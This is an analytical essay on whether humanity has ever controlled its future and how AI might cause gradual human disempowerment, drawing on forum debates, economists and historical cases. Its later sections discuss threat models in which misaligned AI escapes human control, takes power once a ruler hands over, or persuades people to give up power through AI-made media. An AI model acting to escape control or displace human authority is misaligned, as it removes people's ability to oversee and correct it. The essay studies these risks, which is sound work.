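Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, noticed that people who feared AI were talking less about sudden extinction and more about "humanity losing control of its future". In *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*, a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he objected that humanity has never had that control, in a fairly strong sense. Nobody decided that farming would replace foraging, that slavery would become common or that states would grow more complex. He argued that no generation really gets to choose the future as long as societies compete strongly or drift at random.

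The history of farming supports Garfinkel, because no institution existed that could have chosen whether to adopt it. But in 1987 governments agreed to limit CFCs to protect the ozone layer, and fewer people will get skin cancer in the 2060s because they did. Garfinkel is right about the overall direction of history, but people have sometimes chosen particular outcomes that last for generations.

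Garfinkel suggested three more precise worries. Even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives, future people might be unusually unhappy with their world, or humanity might miss a rare chance to coordinate well enough to choose its future. Any of these could happen even if AI systems did roughly what their users intended. He compared the third to the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The plan failed for political reasons, which a different bomb design would not have changed.

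Garfinkel also distinguished control over the distant future from control over one's own life. In the film *The Matrix*, machines keep people in a simulated world. Those people may have no less control over the long-run future than foragers did twenty thousand years ago, but they have far less control over their own lives than those foragers, who could often leave a camp they disliked.

One reply to Garfinkel was that humanity can lose the potential for control without ever having had control. A twelve-year-old who has never voted still loses something if the country abolishes elections. This reply seems right, and it answers the objection to the phrase "losing control". But it makes the loss harder to measure, because nobody knows how much control people would otherwise have gained.

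The economist Robin Hanson made a related argument in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), on his blog Overcoming Bias. Human cultures can vary enormously, and over the past 100,000 years they have changed about as fast as technology and the economy. Hanson expects technology and the economy to change more than fifty times faster within the next century or so. If culture kept pace, at fifty times the present speed, a century of cultural change would take two years. People alive today would then share the world with more powerful descendants whose values they rejected, even if nobody built an AI.

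Hanson thinks the most likely future with AI is fairly orderly. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay in Quillette, he expects law and competition to push companies towards AIs that behave well and give customers what they want. AIs might slowly gain a larger share of the world's wealth, and people might live comfortably on their investments but no longer run civilisation. People who own nothing would be in trouble if this happened suddenly, so Hanson proposes insurance that would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of assets if AI took most jobs. He admits on his blog that nobody can be sure AIs would let humans retire in peace.

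The best reply to both men is that human biology has limited how far societies could drift. Someone in the exchange with Garfinkel remarked that people's values today do not look very different from those of 150,000 years ago. Garfinkel agreed that values would not drift "arbitrarily far" without new technology. He wrote that biology gives people at least a strong bias towards certain values and that AI systems need not share it, so anyone worried about future beings with terrible values has good reason to focus on AI. Hanson answers that AIs will at first take over roles that people held, which should keep their behaviour roughly human.

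The cases support the reply about biology. Dutch parents in 1972 wanted much the same thing for their children as Cincinnati parents had in 1923, though almost everything else about their lives was different. Biology also limited what an economy could do. Uruk treated its workers badly, but it could not stop growing food, because everyone from the king to the canal diggers had to eat. An economy run by machines would not have to feed anyone. Past drift is therefore a poor guide to how far society could drift with AI, even if people had as little control over past drift as Garfinkel says.

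### A recent and partial ability to choose

*On the emergence of history's reins*, an essay on the same forum, argues that people have only begun to acquire collective choice, and that AI could either strengthen it or end it. For most of the past, it argues, physics, evolution and the spread of customs shaped the world without foresight. People can plan, and they have managed projects as large as mass vaccination. But they rarely try to decide what international politics should look like in fifty years, and they usually do badly when they try. They do not understand the long-run effects of their actions, they care more about the near future, and they struggle to cooperate.

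The essay uses the term Choice Transition for a change after which deliberate decisions would determine which new forces can shape the world. It would require people or institutions that could work together and had enough power, foresight and concern for the long term. They might be a dictatorship or a well-informed democracy. Whoever gained this position could probably keep it, so the change might be permanent.

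AI could help by forecasting the effects of policies and by negotiating agreements. Two governments might each give their secrets to a temporary AI negotiator, let the negotiators work out a treaty, and then delete both so that nothing leaked. But AI could also make competition harsher. A company today can afford to spend money on its owners' values because its rivals are inefficient too. If AI made every rival as efficient as possible, a company that spent anything on those values might go bankrupt.

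In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi describes three things that could prevent competition from deciding the future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants, and strong cooperation between states could do the same. Defence could also become so much easier than attack that a society could safely ignore its rivals. Assadi assumes that competition will decide the future if none of these happens.

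Suppose a world government has a 50 percent chance of forming, strong cooperation has a 50 percent chance if it doesn't, and easy defence has a 50 percent chance if both fail. The chance of getting none of them is then 12.5 percent (0.5³). For that to fall below 1 percent, each of the three chances would have to be nearly 80 percent. The true risk could be higher, because a world government might form and still choose badly or not at all.

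These conditions fit several cases. The Tokugawa shoguns governed all the rival lords, and the sea made Japan easy to defend until steamships arrived. Countries cooperated successfully under the Montreal Protocol, though the problem was unusually easy. The Dutch rebuilt their streets without any of the three conditions, but safer streets did not make them vulnerable to a rival. Assadi acknowledges that modern societies keep many costly habits of this kind. These societies may be able to keep them only because they are far richer than they need to be to survive, and because technology changes too quickly for competition to eliminate inefficient practices. Neither the wealth nor the rapid change is certain to last.

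The record only weakly supports the idea that people are steadily getting better at collective choice. Nobody could have negotiated a treaty on farming, whereas governments have eradicated smallpox and cut nuclear arsenals by more than four-fifths. But people can also lose the ability to choose collectively. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026, and the network that detected illegal CFC-11 is shrinking.

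Assadi counts a future as chosen if leaders choose it. By that definition, a permanent dictatorship would count as chosen, even though it would still disempower most people.

### The people who lived through earlier transitions

*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that farming and industry both harmed most of the people immediately affected. It accepts that technology has made people richer, healthier and freer in the long run, as optimists about AI often point out. Vaccines, sanitation and refrigerators helped people almost at once, but the essay suggests that technologies which change how people produce and organise tend to benefit the powerful first, and that AI is one of these technologies.

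The essay's evidence is thin. It relies heavily on a list of five great transformations that ChatGPT supplied, and the follow-up question was, by its own account, a leading one. Its claim that farming greatly worsened health for ten thousand years is stronger than the skeletal evidence supports, since people in the Levant and China changed little in size. Commenters added that child labour and deadly cities were much older than factories, and that electricity and the telephone spread with far less harm.

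Early industrial Britain offers better evidence. Robert Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, argued that in the first half of the nineteenth century real wages stagnated while output per worker rose, the profit rate doubled, and profits took a growing share of national income at the expense of labour and land. By Allen's figures, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels' Pause?* (2019), output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, and real wages rose by 12 percent.

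If workers received 60 of every 100 units they produced in 1780, then by 1840 they would have produced 146 units and received about 67, so their share would have fallen from 60 percent to 46 percent. Wages started to grow in line with productivity only after the middle of the nineteenth century.

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts disputed this. ITIF (2020), a technology think tank, reports his estimate that wages rose by 12 percent and output per worker by 16 percent between 1770 and 1820. The two sets of figures cover different periods, so they do not directly contradict each other. But Crafts also denied that workers' share of income had fallen much. His *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2022) distinguishes what a wage can buy from how much the employer must sell to pay it. Suppose a weaver's pay rises by 20 percent while the price of cloth stays the same and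 bread becomes 10 percent more expensive. The employer must sell 20 percent more cloth to cover the weaver's wage, but the weaver can buy only 9 percent more bread. Living standards could therefore grow slowly without employers keeping most of the gains.

Crafts saw the slow productivity gains from the new machines as the main problem. Labour productivity grew by less than 0.4 percent a year from 1770 to 1830, according to ITIF. In *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (2021), Crafts even suggested that slow wage growth may have been a good outcome given how fast the population was growing.

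Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimated annual incomes instead of relying on daily wages. They concluded that growth had begun in the late sixteenth century because people worked more days a year, according to the Adam Smith Institute's *We're sorry but we don't actually believe this*. A family that earns more only by working more days is not necessarily better off.

These estimates measure benefit rather than control, but the dispute matters for AI. If Crafts is right, British workers waited decades for higher wages mainly because there was not much extra output to share. That would be little comfort if AI made output grow very quickly and AI's owners kept the proceeds. Allen's account is the more worrying precedent, because it describes workers missing out on large gains while employers still needed them. Wages eventually caught up even in Allen's account, but they might not if employers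 no longer needed workers.

### Would strikes, votes and boycotts still work?

Some British workers revolted before wages caught up. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots from 1830. Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, uses both episodes in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) to argue that a slow, smooth loss of human control is unlikely. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that corrects them, and that people in their scenario look on while society slides towards catastrophe.

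He expects conflict instead. People whose incomes depend on AI companies might form one political bloc, and people who have lost jobs or independence might form another. Psychologists have found that people often fight to get back a freedom they feel somebody is taking away. AI is also unlikely to spread in the same way through the European Union, China and the United States, because their institutions are so different.

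People may react before the technology arrives. A false rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. A prediction can also prevent what it predicts. If enough people believe that AI is about to take over, they may restrict it before it can. Jedlička calls a sudden social change set off by the expectation of advanced AI a "social singularity".

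The record partly supports Jedlička. Residents of Cincinnati organised against fast cars, Dutch parents blocked streets and Americans stopped buying CFC sprays. Governments also acted on CFCs before scientists had proved what caused the ozone hole. But resistance often failed. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The Swing rioters had more success, and the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé thought they had slowed the spread of threshing machines. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the people in power. He also warns against survivorship bias, because societies that have escaped every trap so far may just have been lucky.

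The more serious difficulty is that many forms of resistance, most clearly strikes, work because somebody needs the people who resist. In 2023 Hollywood writers stopped work for 148 days and won a contract under which studios could not make them use AI. The strike worked because the studios needed scripts. If machines could write scripts that audiences liked just as much, a strike would cost the studios nothing.

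Boycotts could remain effective longer than strikes because they depend on people's spending rather than their work. People who live on investments or state benefits can still refuse to buy something. But if a company makes 90 percent of its sales to other automated companies, a boycott by every human customer would cost it at most 10 percent of its revenue.

Votes also depend only indirectly on work, because officials, police officers and soldiers have to accept the result. When the Iranian army declared itself neutral in 1979, the government fell. A government with automated police would not face that risk.

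David Duvenaud argued in his interview with Wiblin that governments would have new reasons to restrict protest. States can tolerate people blocking roads when most of them have jobs to go to. If 30 or 40 percent of the population had nothing else to do, he thought, the state would collapse unless it cracked down. The state would also no longer need to let people move freely so that they could work.

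Wiblin noticed that people would be losing their political power just when they had more time than ever to make trouble. If protest could bring down the state, people would still have a good deal of power, at least for a while. Duvenaud's prediction therefore depends on the government acting before the protesters win.

Retired people are a useful test because they keep their votes and pensions after they stop working. Hanson, writing in Quillette, thinks working adults don't seize retired people's property mainly because they fear being punished or becoming the next victims. Retired people also have children who vote, and most workers expect to retire one day. Fear might still protect people after full automation, but these ties between workers and retired people would not, because machines will never become human pensioners.

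Jedlička's argument is therefore strongest for the years before AI can replace most workers. During those years, people would still have their old means of resistance and could use them to obtain laws, shares in companies or guaranteed incomes. If they wait until they are no longer needed as workers, those means will be weaker.

### How far AI had replaced people

Early studies found some displacement but no general loss of work. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) followed about 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations where chatbots seemed likely to matter, and found no significant effect on their earnings or hours up to 2024. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2025 that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022, relative to less exposed jobs. Employment among older workers in the same jobs had held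 steady. Other changes in the economy may explain part of that difference.

These studies cover only the first years after ChatGPT appeared, when AI could do much less by itself than it can now. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* likewise describes faster research and software development with little effect on total employment so far, but warns against assuming this will continue. Farming's first effects were also good, because people had more food.

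Leaders have also begun to use AI in their decisions. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he consulted chatbots for a second opinion. The next month Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system the title of minister for public procurement. Both kept the power to overrule the AI, since Kristersson could ignore the chatbots' advice and Rama remained responsible for the system.

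Employment figures are an imperfect measure of people's bargaining power, because a company may keep all its staff and still be able to run without them if they strike. Nobody seems to have measured how many companies could do this.

### If systems escaped while they needed people

The nuclear arms race continued for decades although thousands of people had to build, guard and pay for the weapons. A similar system that needed no people might escape human control even more easily, but this does not follow from the historical record alone.

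People can stop a system they work in, but they can also defend it. French drivers, American utility investors and Air Force officers all helped preserve systems that other people wanted to change. Suppose a coal industry employs 100,000 people in districts that decide elections. If machines replace them, no workers are left to strike, expose wrongdoing or refuse an illegal order. But the industry also loses most of the voters who protected it, so a government might find it easier to close the industry down.

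A technology can also run without workers and still do what people want. An automatic lift needs no operator, but it takes passengers where they want to go and stops when somebody cuts the power. Getting from the arms race to gradual disempowerment requires assuming that AI could do nearly all the work, including maintaining itself, and that law, ownership and the off switch would fail.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson argued that the argument's missing assumption is usually misaligned AI, meaning AI that does not do what its users want. He thought the convincing versions either rely on misalignment or end with a few people holding power over everyone else. In his view, people might lose their wages, but some would still own companies and land, and AI could invest their money for them. Governments could tax AIs' income, and human customers would still decide which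 films and books succeeded. The few dozen people running the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control. Davidson could imagine everyone losing power even with well-aligned AI, but he guessed that this was about ten times less likely than either a small group seizing power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Jan Kulveit replied that the answer depends on what "aligned" means. He thought the argument still held if AI did what its developers wanted and settled conflicts between their wishes reasonably well. He pointed out that property is safe only as long as a state protects it, so people without wages would depend on the state even more. Another participant added that someone who loses their savings but can still work will not starve, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension might.

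Kulveit also doubted that people with formal power would keep real power. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say in what it collects or how the government spends the money. An AI that works for a government might similarly serve the institution rather than the person at the top. One critic answered that English kings did not lose their power smoothly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and others drove out James II, which looks more like a violent AI takeover than a gradual one.

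The same critic suggested a better parallel. French aristocrats read Voltaire partly because few writers who flattered them were as witty, and some came to accept ideas that weakened their position. AI-made books and films might persuade people to give up power in the same way. But if witty work became cheap to produce, people who wanted to keep power in human hands could make equally entertaining work with a small share of the money.

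Another co-author of the paper described how leaders could lose control without any misalignment. A ruler might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting an AI take over afterwards. Rivals who refused such bargains might fall behind, so they would face pressure to accept them too. Davidson answered that the ruler could instead hand over to an AI that represented human interests, but granted that competition might push people to hand power to AI that was not well enough aligned.

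It seems that most people could lose their influence even without misaligned AI. Oil money has already helped some rulers ignore their subjects, and obedient AI could help them more. It is harder to explain how the rulers themselves would lose control without misaligned AI or a rivalry they could not end. Davidson thinks so few leaders could easily reach an agreement. The nuclear arms race counts against this. It had only two main participants, and both wanted to avoid nuclear war, but they did not sign a treaty that cut their arsenals until 1987, about four decades after the race began.
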